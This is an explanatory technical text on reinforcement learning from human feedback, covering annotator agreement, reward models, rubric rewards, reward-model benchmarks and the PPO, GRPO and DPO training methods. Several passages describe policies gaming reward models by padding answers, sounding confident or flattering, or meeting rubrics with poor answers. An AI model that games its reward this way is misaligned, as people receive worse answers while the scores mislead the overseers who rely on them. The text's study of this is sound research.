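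Chance agreement also depends on how often judges use each answer. If two judges each approve 90% of outputs at random, they will agree 82% of the time, so high raw agreement can occur with a low kappa. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four language models judged whether legal answers were faithful to their sources. They agreed 84.3% of the time, yet their kappa for faithfulness was lower than for the other qualities they judged.

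Labels can be wrong even when agreement is high, because judges who share a shortcut will agree with one another. If the appendix has the right figures, contractors judging summaries agreed with each other 46% of the time and with the researchers 38% of the time. That difference would fit a shared habit of checking for copying, although the margin of error is wide.

Using more raters per item makes the average judgement more reliable but raises the cost of labelling. For audio preferences, *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that moderate reliability took three or four raters per item, and that good reliability would cost about nine times as much as using one rater.

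### Why judges disagree

Low agreement between judges can come from carelessness, unclear instructions, outputs of nearly equal quality or real differences of taste. Each needs a different remedy, so a team has to identify the cause.

Easy questions can help identify careless annotators. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, sometimes showed annotators a response to the wrong prompt, and the annotators marked it down over 97% of the time. Low reliability scores need some caution, because in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), most annotators with extremely low scores had labelled too few items for a stable estimate.

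Unclear instructions lead judges to apply different standards, even when each judge is consistent. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Better instructions can fix this, but more labels won't. Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking judges to describe what is wrong with a summary, since people who disagree about its worst fault may still accept each other's criticisms.

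Even careful judges who understand the task disagree when outputs are nearly equal. This probably explains much of the disagreement among the researchers who wrote the instructions. A "tie" option helps, but judges can overuse it. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the experts who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus.

Careful judges comparing clearly different outputs can still disagree because their tastes differ. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets of chatbot responses with several judges per pair. They excluded pairs on which every judge had only a slight preference or none, and still found opposing choices in 39% of one dataset and 24% of the other. They then examined the causes of 50 of these disagreements from each dataset. Length contributed to 38% and 44% of them, an ambiguous prompt to about a fifth, and errors in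 the responses to 14% and 24%. The samples are small and the researchers agreed only moderately when coding the causes (a kappa of about 0.6), but carelessness clearly wasn't the main cause.

People also disagree with themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where one person had rated the same or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations, 20% of such pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 17% of ratings for requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

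Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't fully explain this inconsistency, because it persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. They think people often have no settled opinion and make one up when asked. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, since inconsistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. The measure may account for part of that gap, because someone who gives almost every request the maximum harm rating will look very consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators would produce a better reward model.

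### Confident wording hides errors

Most judges share some mistakes, so averaging can't remove them. Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone makes people miss factual errors. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer assertively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers to mark errors. The researchers checked 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals to answer.

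| Hidden instruction | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive and authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, but crowdworkers found the fewest in them. The crowdworkers had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so the task called for more than a first impression. The researchers checked only about 60 outputs per style themselves, and an independent panel would have been a better standard. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for a few disputed cases to explain.

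Assertiveness also correlated strongly with overall quality ratings (0.68). A policy could therefore raise its reward by sounding more certain. It could also do so through flattery.

### Labels written by a language model

A language model can make the comparisons instead of a person. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, gave a model instructions, a prompt and two candidate responses labelled 1 and 2. They used the model's probabilities of answering "1" and "2" as the label, so a close call could count as 60% to 40%. Because models tend to favour the response in a particular position, they ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. Asking the model to explain its reasoning first brought its labels closer to human ones.

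Human evaluators preferred summaries from a policy trained on AI labels to those of the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels. The difference was not statistically significant, and the two policies tied when compared directly. On a task that called for harmless replies, 88% of replies from the policy trained on AI labels were harmless, compared with 76% from the policy trained on human labels.

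AI preference labels are attractive mainly because they cost less than human ones. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, since updated) gives the 2026 price of a human label as about $1, sometimes more than $10, and that of an AI label as less than one cent.

Even an older model, GPT-3.5, agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Bansal and colleagues used three people's answers as the standard and compared a fourth person with the model. The person matched the standard 62.7% of the time and the model 60.5%, with half credit when only one side declared a tie. But different people's errors partly cancel out, whereas a single model repeats its bias in every label, so a larger dataset doesn't reduce that bias.

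*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) lists several well-known biases of this kind: preferences for longer responses, for a particular position and for text from the judge's own model family. Model judges can disagree with people even when the text is human-written. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a model rated the written feedback of two human teaching assistants about equally, although human evaluators considered one substantially better. Models can also pick up biases from human preference data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models, including reward models, for several stylistic biases and found that they contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

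Some teams use a small set of human labels to guide or correct AI labels. Liu and colleagues gave their labelling models examples of similar pairs that people had already judged, randomised the order of the responses, and combined the answers of several models. Their curated dataset contains 26 million pairs, far more than people could have labelled, and their tests showed that the human labels improved the result. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) instead uses human labels to correct the AI judge's bias, which worked better than mixing the two kinds of label.

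## Fitting a reward model and testing it

After collecting human judgements, a team fits a reward model, a network whose scores reproduce those judgements. Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for experiments where judges compare items in pairs.

### From comparisons to a loss

Bradley and Terry gave each item a positive strength. They assumed that a judge picks A over B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths, so an item three times as strong as its rival wins three comparisons out of four. A network can output negative numbers, so reward models output a score r and use exp(r) as the strength. Dividing through by exp(r(A)) leaves only the difference between the scores:

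P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose the network gives one summary a score of 2.0 and another 0.9. The difference is 1.1, and the predicted probability that a person prefers the first summary is 0.75.

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. The loss for each judgement is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the person's answer. In the example, the loss is 0.29 if the person preferred the first summary and 1.39 if they preferred the second. The push on the scores is proportional to the probability the network gave to the other answer, which is 0.25 in the first case and 0.75 in the second, so the unexpected answer pushes the scores three times as hard as the expected one.

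If 100 people judge this pair and 75 choose the first summary, a gap of 1.1 gives the lowest total loss. If all 100 choose it, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, without limit. Most pairs in a real dataset have only one label, so they look unanimous. A network that sees them too often can keep widening the gaps without learning anything about other outputs. Lambert reports that most developers therefore go through the data only once.

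Adding 5 to both scores gives 7.0 and 5.9 but leaves the difference, probability and loss unchanged, so the network learns only score differences from comparisons. Both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt, so the network could even add a different constant for every prompt without changing the loss. A poem that scores 3.0 therefore isn't necessarily better than tax advice that scores 1.0.

Developers therefore normalise the scores before using them as rewards. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe one method in *Nemotron-Cascade*, NVIDIA's account of training a family of reasoning models. They score several outputs for the same prompt, subtract the average from each score and divide by the standard deviation. They then squeeze the results into the range from −1 to 1, because raw scores have no limit and a single extreme one can destabilise training.

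### A language model with one output

A language model converts its input text into a long list of numbers, which its last layer turns into a probability for every possible next word. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with one that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a single score. The new layer usually does this at the end of the output, when the network has processed the whole prompt and answer.

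In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model LLaMA, the list has 4,096 numbers. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that if training adjusted only the new weights, the fit would be an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two such lists. In practice, training adjusts the whole network. Image reward models work in much the same way, but use a network that can process pictures.

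Wang and colleagues built their main reward model from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model with 72 billion parameters, and trained it for one pass over 82,000 pairs of responses. They made some of these pairs by having a weaker model answer the prompt and a stronger model answer a slightly off-topic version of it. The weaker model's response was labelled as preferred, so the reward model couldn't get these pairs right just by picking the stronger model's response.

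A reward model's accuracy depends heavily on the model it is built from. On RewardBench, a widely used test in which guessing gets about half the pairs right, a reward model built on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 93.2%. One built on the newer Qwen3 of the same size scored 91.7%, but only 46.4% in the mode where Qwen3 reasons before answering. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen3's training focused on mathematics and code at the expense of general preferences.

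### Ties, margins and rankings

The basic formula doesn't cover ties, where a judge finds two outputs equally good. Wang and colleagues dropped tied pairs. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each output, which makes the loss the average of the losses for the two possible preferences. That average is 0.84 when the outputs' scores differ by 1.1 and 0.69 when they are equal, so training on ties pulls the scores together.

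Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, treat a ranking of several outputs as a series of choices, first the best of all the outputs, then the best of those that remain. For a tie, they add up the probabilities of every strict order compatible with it. With only two outputs, these probabilities always add up to 1, so a tie has no effect on training. In a longer list, training can still use the fact that both tied outputs beat a third.

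Some judges also say how much better one output is. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score gap before computing the loss. If the judges rated two outputs 5 and 2, the margin could be 3, and a score gap of 1.1 would produce a loss of 2.04 instead of 0.29. Lambert reports that Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk with scale.

### What the formula assumes

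The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one score per output explains everybody's choices. Suppose 60 of 100 people strongly prefer a blunt answer and 40 strongly prefer a gentle one. The fitted gap between the two scores is 0.41, the logarithm of 60/40. The gap would be the same if all 100 people were nearly indifferent and each had a 60% chance of choosing the blunt answer. The scores therefore don't show whether people disagree strongly or barely have a preference. When people do disagree, fitting the model combines their preferences as a voting rule would, though nobody chose that rule.

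The loss also treats every label as separate evidence with independent error. For InstructGPT, a 2022 model from OpenAI, labellers ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and when OpenAI shuffled them into the dataset as unrelated examples, the reward model overfitted. Lambert describes the remedy of keeping all pairs from one prompt in the same training batch and averaging their losses.

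Mistakes that judges share, such as overlooking errors in confident prose, are harder to fix because collecting more labels only makes the reward model fit those mistakes more precisely.

Finally, scores can't represent circular preferences. If people choose A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, the formula predicts that they will choose A over C 90% of the time. Suppose instead that three judges rank the outputs A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each judge is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The best fit gives all three outputs the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, so the reward doesn't reflect any of these majority preferences. A network that reads two outputs together and picks one can represent circular preferences, but it doesn't give a score for a single output.

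### Reward models that write an assessment first

A standard reward model produces its score in one pass, without working through a calculation or checking a claim in writing. Generative reward models write an assessment before they score. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, describe DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter model that works as follows:

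1. It reads a prompt and one or more responses.
2. It writes down the principles that a good response to this prompt should meet.
3. It writes a critique of each response in light of those principles.
4. It gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10, which a program extracts from the text.

The training labels reflect human judgement. The researchers had language models write many assessments and kept those that gave the top score to the response labelled best. They left out prompts on which every attempt succeeded, because these were too easy. They fine-tuned the model on the kept assessments, then trained it with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 when its scores put the response labelled best first and −1 when they didn't.

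DeepSeek-GRM's written assessments vary from one attempt to the next, so it can assess the same responses many times and add up the scores. Its average score over four sets of tests was 69.9 with one assessment and 71.0 with 32. The average rose to 72.8 when a second reward model, built on the same 27-billion-parameter base, picked out the better half of the 32 assessments. A Bradley-Terry model with the same starting model and compatible training data averaged 68.6, but it beat even the best version of DeepSeek-GRM on two of the four sets, including the one with verifiable answers. The gain is modest for the extra computation, since DeepSeek-GRM has to write 32 full assessments where the Bradley-Terry model needs a single pass per response.

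A scale with only ten possible scores is also coarse. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a variant in which the model ends its explanation with a verdict for A or B, and the score is the log probability of that verdict.

Lee, Bai and colleagues built LatentRM, which combines written assessments with numerical scores. One network generates an assessment, and a second takes it as input and outputs the scores. The first network receives a higher reward when its text makes the human ranking more probable under the second, so it learns to generate text that helps predict the ranking. The researchers trained all the models in the table from the same 4-billion-parameter language model. Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings, with 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. RM-Bench tests whether reward models detect subtle errors and resist stylistic bias, and PPE Correctness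 tests them on hard reasoning problems.

| Type of reward model | Held-out data from the training sources (Kendall's tau) | RM-Bench (%) | PPE Correctness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.673 | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| Written assessment only | 0.588 | 81.3 | 64.0 |
| Both, trained with separate objectives | 0.706 | 81.7 | 71.9 |
| Both, trained together (LatentRM) | 0.712 | 82.8 | 72.1 |

Most of the improvement came from using both kinds of output. Training them together added little, and each result comes from a single run.

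A written assessment makes a score easier to inspect, but it may not be the reason for the score. *RubricBench* (2026) warns that generative judges often make up criticisms to justify a biased verdict.

### Rubric rewards

Rubric rewards limit this freedom by fixing the criteria before the judge assesses the answer. A reward calculation has three steps:

1. Experts or a language model write a list of criteria for the prompt. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if it describes a fault.
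2. A checker decides whether the answer meets each criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses code where an exact check is possible and a language model where the criterion depends on meaning.
3. A formula combines the decisions into one reward.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores an answer by adding up the weights of the desired properties it has and the faults it avoids, then dividing by the sum of all the weights, ignoring minus signs in both sums. Suppose a medical answer should name the likely cause (weight 5), say when to see a doctor (weight 3), and not recommend a prescription drug (weight −2). An answer that names the cause and avoids the drug but does not say when to see a doctor scores (5 + 2) / 10, or 0.7.

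Adding up the weights of separate criteria lets good style make up for a dangerous mistake. The survey *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026) describes stricter formulas, such as one that gives a reward only if the answer meets every criterion. Other systems show a judge model the whole rubric and ask for one overall score. In an early comparison, this did better than adding up separate decisions, but it makes the reward harder to trace.

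In medicine and science, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that training with rubrics significantly outperformed training with a judge's overall ratings. Checking answers against a rubric can be cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts, with an average of 7.4 expert-curated criteria each, to train a small model, holding back a fifth of the prompts for validation. The judge cost about $12 for the whole run, or roughly a tenth of a cent per answer, but the human work behind the roughly 3,000 criteria was more expensive. The average rubric score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the prompts and then declined. Style and format improved most, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet.

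Language models can write the criteria for far less, but they leave some out. In one example from *RubricArmor* (2026), the generated rubric checked only whether the answer named the right capital, so an answer with another factual error still received full reward. Poor criteria can also make a judge worse. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) found that giving judges generated rubrics often lowered their accuracy on two standard benchmarks. Liu, Wang and colleagues had similarly found that GPT-4o's own principles did not improve its accuracy on difficult chat comparisons (75.9%, against 76.1% without them), but that keeping only principles that had led to correct verdicts raised it to 77.8%.

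With rubrics, people choose criteria and weights instead of comparing answers. They still need to review the checker's decisions, and to revise the rubric when a policy learns to satisfy it with poor answers.

### Held-out accuracy and its ceiling

The simplest test of a reward model is its accuracy on pairs left out of training, meaning how often it gives the higher score to the output the person preferred. The test pairs should come from new prompts, because pairs that share a prompt with the training data are too easy.

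Because people disagree about which output is better, a reward model cannot match their judgements 100% of the time. Suppose that in every pair, 75% of people prefer the same output. Two people then agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), but a reward model that always picks the majority's choice matches a new person's answer 75% of the time. If people are instead unanimous on a quarter of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, two people still agree 62.5% of the time, but no reward model can exceed 62.5% accuracy. The agreement rate between people therefore gives only a range for the highest accuracy a reward model can reach, and a team needs several labels per pair to find where in that range it lies.

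High held-out accuracy shows only that a reward model works on data like its training data. In Lee, Bai and colleagues' table, the score-only model clearly outperformed the purely generative one on data from the training sources, but it was 5.6 points worse on RM-Bench.

### Editing one thing at a time

Testers can find out what a reward model's score depends on by changing one property of a good answer and scoring it again. Inserting a wrong date should lower the score, while adding padding or bullet points should not raise it. Ordinary preference pairs can't separate these effects because the two answers differ in many ways at once.

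RM-Bench applies the same idea on a larger scale, with about 4,000 pairs whose two responses come from the same language model and may differ only subtly in content. Lee, Bai and colleagues' score-only model was right on 86.7% of the easy pairs but only 61.6% of the hard pairs, where style is most misleading. LatentRM fell only from 83.5% to 81.3%, so a test on the easy pairs alone would have favoured the model that style affects more.

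### RewardBench 2

Published benchmarks let a team compare its reward model with others. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which were unreleased questions that people had put to chatbots. Most prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. "Right" mostly means correct or compliant with instructions, which avoids much of the disagreement in preference labels. The last column gives the percentage scores of the best model in the benchmark's 2025 results, an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2.

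| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong answers | How the researchers checked | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, some of them deliberate | Two language models had to agree | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Wrong result | Majority vote, then by hand | 77.6 |
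| Safety | 450 | They comply when they should refuse | Rubrics, then by hand | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different request | By hand, for the method only | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Incorrect, where several other answers are correct | By hand | 81.2 |

The ties domain includes requests such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. A reward model that strongly preferred "red" to "green" would push a policy to give the same answer every time.

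Malik and colleagues tested more than 100 reward models, and leading ones scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The best model averaged 84.1%, ahead of much larger language models acting as judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5%. Gemini was far better at mathematics, however, with 89.8%. They also trained their own reward models and found that a second pass through the data sometimes helped, contrary to the usual advice. Eight of their eighteen best models were trained with two passes.

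Researchers have used best-of-n sampling to check whether benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model is. In this method, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In a test of 113 reward models with 16 answers per prompt, the correlation between benchmark score and performance on seven other tasks was 0.87.

In reinforcement learning, however, a reward model with a higher benchmark score did not always produce a better policy. Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models to train the same starting policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones, averaging around 60 on the tasks. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced worse policies. These reward models had been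 built on a different branch of the model family from the policy, or trained on prompts unlike those used in the reinforcement learning.

The benchmark closely resembles best-of-n sampling, since in both cases the reward model picks one answer from a fixed set written by ordinary language models. In reinforcement learning, the policy changes in response to the scores and starts to write answers that were in neither the benchmark nor the training data. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's training recipe on their own base model, rather than download the finished reward model.

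### Reward model size and a saturated benchmark

Nemotron-Cascade shows that a benchmark can fail to reveal differences between reward models once most of them do well on it. Wang and colleagues trained reward models of four sizes on the same kind of data, and the models' RewardBench scores ranged only from 92.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 95.2% for the 72-billion-parameter model.

The differences were much larger when the researchers used the reward models to train a policy. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the policy raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers, and its results on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, dropped substantially once the scoring corrected for style. With the 72-billion-parameter model, the policy's answer lengths stayed far more stable, its style-corrected results were the best, and it scored about 3% higher on a mathematics competition.

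An 8-billion-parameter policy trained against the large reward model improved on nearly every benchmark, but its score on IFEval, which tests exact compliance with instructions, fell from 66.3% to 45.5%. The researchers think the reward model rewarded qualities that conflict with strict rules. Adding mathematics prompts at this stage also lowered the policy's score on competition problems by 2% in early experiments, so the researchers left those prompts to a later stage with exact answer checks.

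### Testing for one person's preferences

General benchmarks leave out what a particular user wants. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built 2,830 pairs of answers to questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question came with criteria for what the person who asked it needed to know. A language model wrote one answer that met these criteria and one that deliberately avoided them. Human annotators rated how well the answers met the criteria, giving the first kind an average of about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

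The best reward model reached 75.9% accuracy in its strongest subject area. This figure should be interpreted cautiously because the reward models received no information about the user in the main test. They could still beat chance, partly because personal criteria overlap with general ones. The annotators also rated the rejected answers 0.3 to 0.7 points lower for general quality. Adding the user's past questions made the reward models less accurate, but first turning that history into explicit criteria restored accuracy and often improved it.

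Ma and colleagues present their benchmark as a faithful predictor of how well a reward model will guide a policy. It did better than two earlier personal benchmarks, but its rank correlations were only 0.26 for best-of-n sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Because the comparison covered six reward models, correlations of that size could easily arise by chance.

### Why equally accurate reward models train different policies

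Accuracy doesn't show what kinds of mistakes a reward model makes. For example, two reward models could each get 900 out of 1,000 pairs right but fail differently. One makes scattered mistakes, which are hard for a policy to exploit and which averaging over several reward models can partly remove. The other is wrong whenever the worse answer is longer, so a policy trained on it can raise the reward on almost any prompt by adding text, as happened with NVIDIA's 7-billion-parameter model.

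Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gap between two answers' scores. A reward model that scores the better answer 0.01 higher is as accurate as one that scores it 2 higher, but it gives the policy a much weaker signal. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Razin and colleagues, which found that the result of training depends on both the reward model's accuracy and the variance of its scores across the policy's own outputs. Normalising the scores enlarges small gaps, but also the noise.

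The pairs in a test may also be unlike anything the policy will write. Lee, Bai and colleagues trained one policy against their score-only model and another against LatentRM, then had a language model compare the policies' answers, with a correction for length. The LatentRM policy won 58.5% of comparisons with the score-only policy and 56.9% with the original policy, which suggests that training against the score-only model made the policy slightly worse.

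### A checklist for accepting a reward model

1. Measure accuracy on new prompts, and compare it with the ceiling that human disagreement allows.
2. Look at each subject separately, and keep prompts out of training where the reward model is weak or an exact check exists.
3. Edit good answers to confirm that errors lower the score and that length, formatting and confident wording don't raise it.
4. Score several outputs per prompt from the policy that will be trained, and check that the gaps between them match people's judgements.
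5. If the reward model writes assessments or applies a rubric, have people check a sample of its decisions and look for missing criteria.
6. Run best-of-n sampling and have people read the winning outputs.
7. Do a short reinforcement learning run, and reject the reward model if its scores rise while people's ratings of new outputs don't.

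## Training a language model against the reward model

Once a reward model has passed its tests, a team can train a policy to get higher scores from it. The policy must also stay close enough to the reference model for those scores to remain reliable. A single formula expresses both aims, and the common training methods approximate its solution in different ways.

### The objective and its ideal solution

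For a prompt x and an output y, the policy receives the reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability of the output under the policy, and π₀(y|x) is its probability under the reference model. The penalty, averaged over the policy's outputs, equals β times the KL divergence.

The coefficient β controls how heavily the policy is penalized for diverging from the reference model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI used 0.05. If the policy becomes ten times as likely as the reference model to write a given summary, the natural logarithm of that ratio is 2.3 and the penalty is 0.05 × 2.3 = 0.115. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score advantage of 0.115 means that about 53% of people would prefer that summary to its rival. With β this small, even a slight predicted improvement can offset the penalty for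 a large change in probability.

Without the penalty, the best policy would answer each prompt with the single highest-scoring output. With it, the best policy spreads its probability over many outputs:

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Dividing by Z(x), the sum of the numerator over all possible outputs, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective shows why this policy is the best one. The objective becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*.

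Suppose the reference model can write only three replies to a prompt. The last two columns give the ideal policy for a strong and a weak penalty.

| Reply | Score | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 28% | 0.2% |
| B | 1 | 30% | 38% | 5% |
| C | 2 | 10% | 34% | 95% |

All three replies remain common with the strong penalty, but with the weak one the policy nearly always writes C, which is a serious problem if the reward model has overrated C. Adding the same constant to all three scores would change nothing, because dividing by Z(x) cancels it. Training therefore doesn't depend on that constant, which comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't determine.

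Nobody can compute the ideal policy for real text, because computing Z(x) requires scoring every possible output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), there are more than 10²²⁵ possible 48-token summaries. Training methods therefore have to approximate the ideal policy from a limited number of outputs.

### Policy-gradient training

The reinforcement learning step uses policy-gradient methods. OpenAI's early language experiments used one called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO compares each output's score with an expected score, since the same score can be good for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one. A separate network, the value function, predicts the finished output's score from the text so far. PPO then makes tokens more likely if they led to a better result than expected and less likely if they led to a worse one.

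PPO also limits how far a single batch of outputs can move the policy. It removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once that probability has moved by more than a set fraction, often 20%, from its value when the policy generated the batch. The KL penalty instead applies to the policy's total distance from the reference model.

The method needs a lot of memory. For its summarisation work, OpenAI kept four networks of equal size: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. The researchers separated the value function from the policy because training a shared network partly destroyed what the policy had learned. The main runs used a million outputs each, and training the larger, 6.7-billion-parameter policy took about 320 GPU-days.

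Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces the value function's estimate of the expected score with the average score of several answers that the policy generates to the same prompt. Each answer's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so a good paragraph in a poor answer becomes less probable. The method relies on many samples to even this out.

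For Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt and made a single update before sampling new ones. They also removed the KL penalty. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) removed it too, when training a newer NVIDIA model on five sets of expert-built tasks. Removing the penalty is easier to justify when a program can check the answer, because the check stays valid however far the policy drifts.

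Wang and colleagues dropped it even while training against a learned reward model, and had to protect the scores in other ways. They reused prompts from the reward model's training data, because prompts unlike that data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. They also added a rule by hand that gave an answer the lowest score in the batch minus 10 if the prompt was in English but the answer contained another language.

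### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling generates n outputs from the reference model and returns the one the reward model scores highest, without changing any weights. The KL divergence from the reference model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for 16 outputs and 3.2 for 64. Quadrupling the number of outputs therefore adds only a little more optimisation, which makes the method fairly safe, but it uses a lot of compute because the model has to generate n outputs for every request.

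In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI used this method to compare its reward models with ROUGE, and the summaries selected by ROUGE stopped improving sooner.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on preference pairs without fitting a reward model first. The derivation, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also presents, starts from the ideal policy:

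1. Solve its formula for the reward: r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).
2. Insert this into the Bradley-Terry model for two outputs A and B. The model uses only the difference between their rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both because they answer the same prompt, so it cancels. The probability of preferring A is the logistic function of β log(π\*(A|x) / π₀(A|x)) − β log(π\*(B|x) / π₀(B|x)).
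3. Replace π\* with the policy in training, and adjust it to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy with the same loss that developers use to fit a reward model, but replaces the reward model's score with β times the log of the ratio between the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to a response. The policy therefore serves as the reward model, and the intractable sum over all possible responses cancels out of the loss. Training needs no sampling and only two networks, the policy and the reference model.

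DPO can move a policy a long way. With β at 0.1, its formula predicts a 75% preference for A over B only if the policy has multiplied the odds of A over B by about 60,000. The overfitting that widens a reward model's score gaps also affects the policy itself in DPO.

The loss also depends only on the gap between A and B, so it can fall while both outputs become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. The lost probability goes to outputs outside the dataset, which nobody has judged.

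DPO's main practical weakness is that it trains on a fixed dataset. In *Rufus-Air*, Amazon's account of training an open language model, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) chose reinforcement learning instead because they wanted the reward to apply to their policy's own outputs.

Other teams repeat DPO on fresh outputs. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) samples two answers from the current policy, has a model judge them against a rubric, and keeps the pair only if the verdict stays the same when the answers are shown in the opposite order. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) samples eight answers per prompt from the policy and uses the ones a reward model scores highest and lowest as the training pair. Both approaches avoid stale data but need a separate judge, which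 standard DPO does not.

### Summarisation with better labels

The 2019 summarisation models learned to copy from the source text, which the labellers liked more than the researchers did. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, published a year later, OpenAI changed how it worked with labellers. It collected comparisons in large batches instead of while the model was training. New labellers received paid training that showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Afterwards, they could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours and sometimes have a video call with a researcher. OpenAI paid them by the hour, so they had no financial reason to rush.

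Before comparing two summaries, labellers wrote down what they understood from each one without seeing the original post. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who had already read the post would miss. The labellers then recorded on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were.

In a sample of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Over the whole training set, labellers agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time. Since guessing would produce 50% agreement, these figures correspond to chance-corrected values of 0.46 to 0.54, compared with less than 0.3 for the 2019 contractors. These values somewhat overstate the improvement because the 2020 figures leave out comparisons in which either person had no preference.

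The dataset contained 64,832 comparisons, only slightly more than in 2019, and most had only one label. Taking the majority answer of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team preferred to use the labellers' time for new comparisons. Cleaning the data generally didn't help. Removing low-confidence labels made the reward models worse, and removing the workers who agreed least with the researchers didn't improve them.

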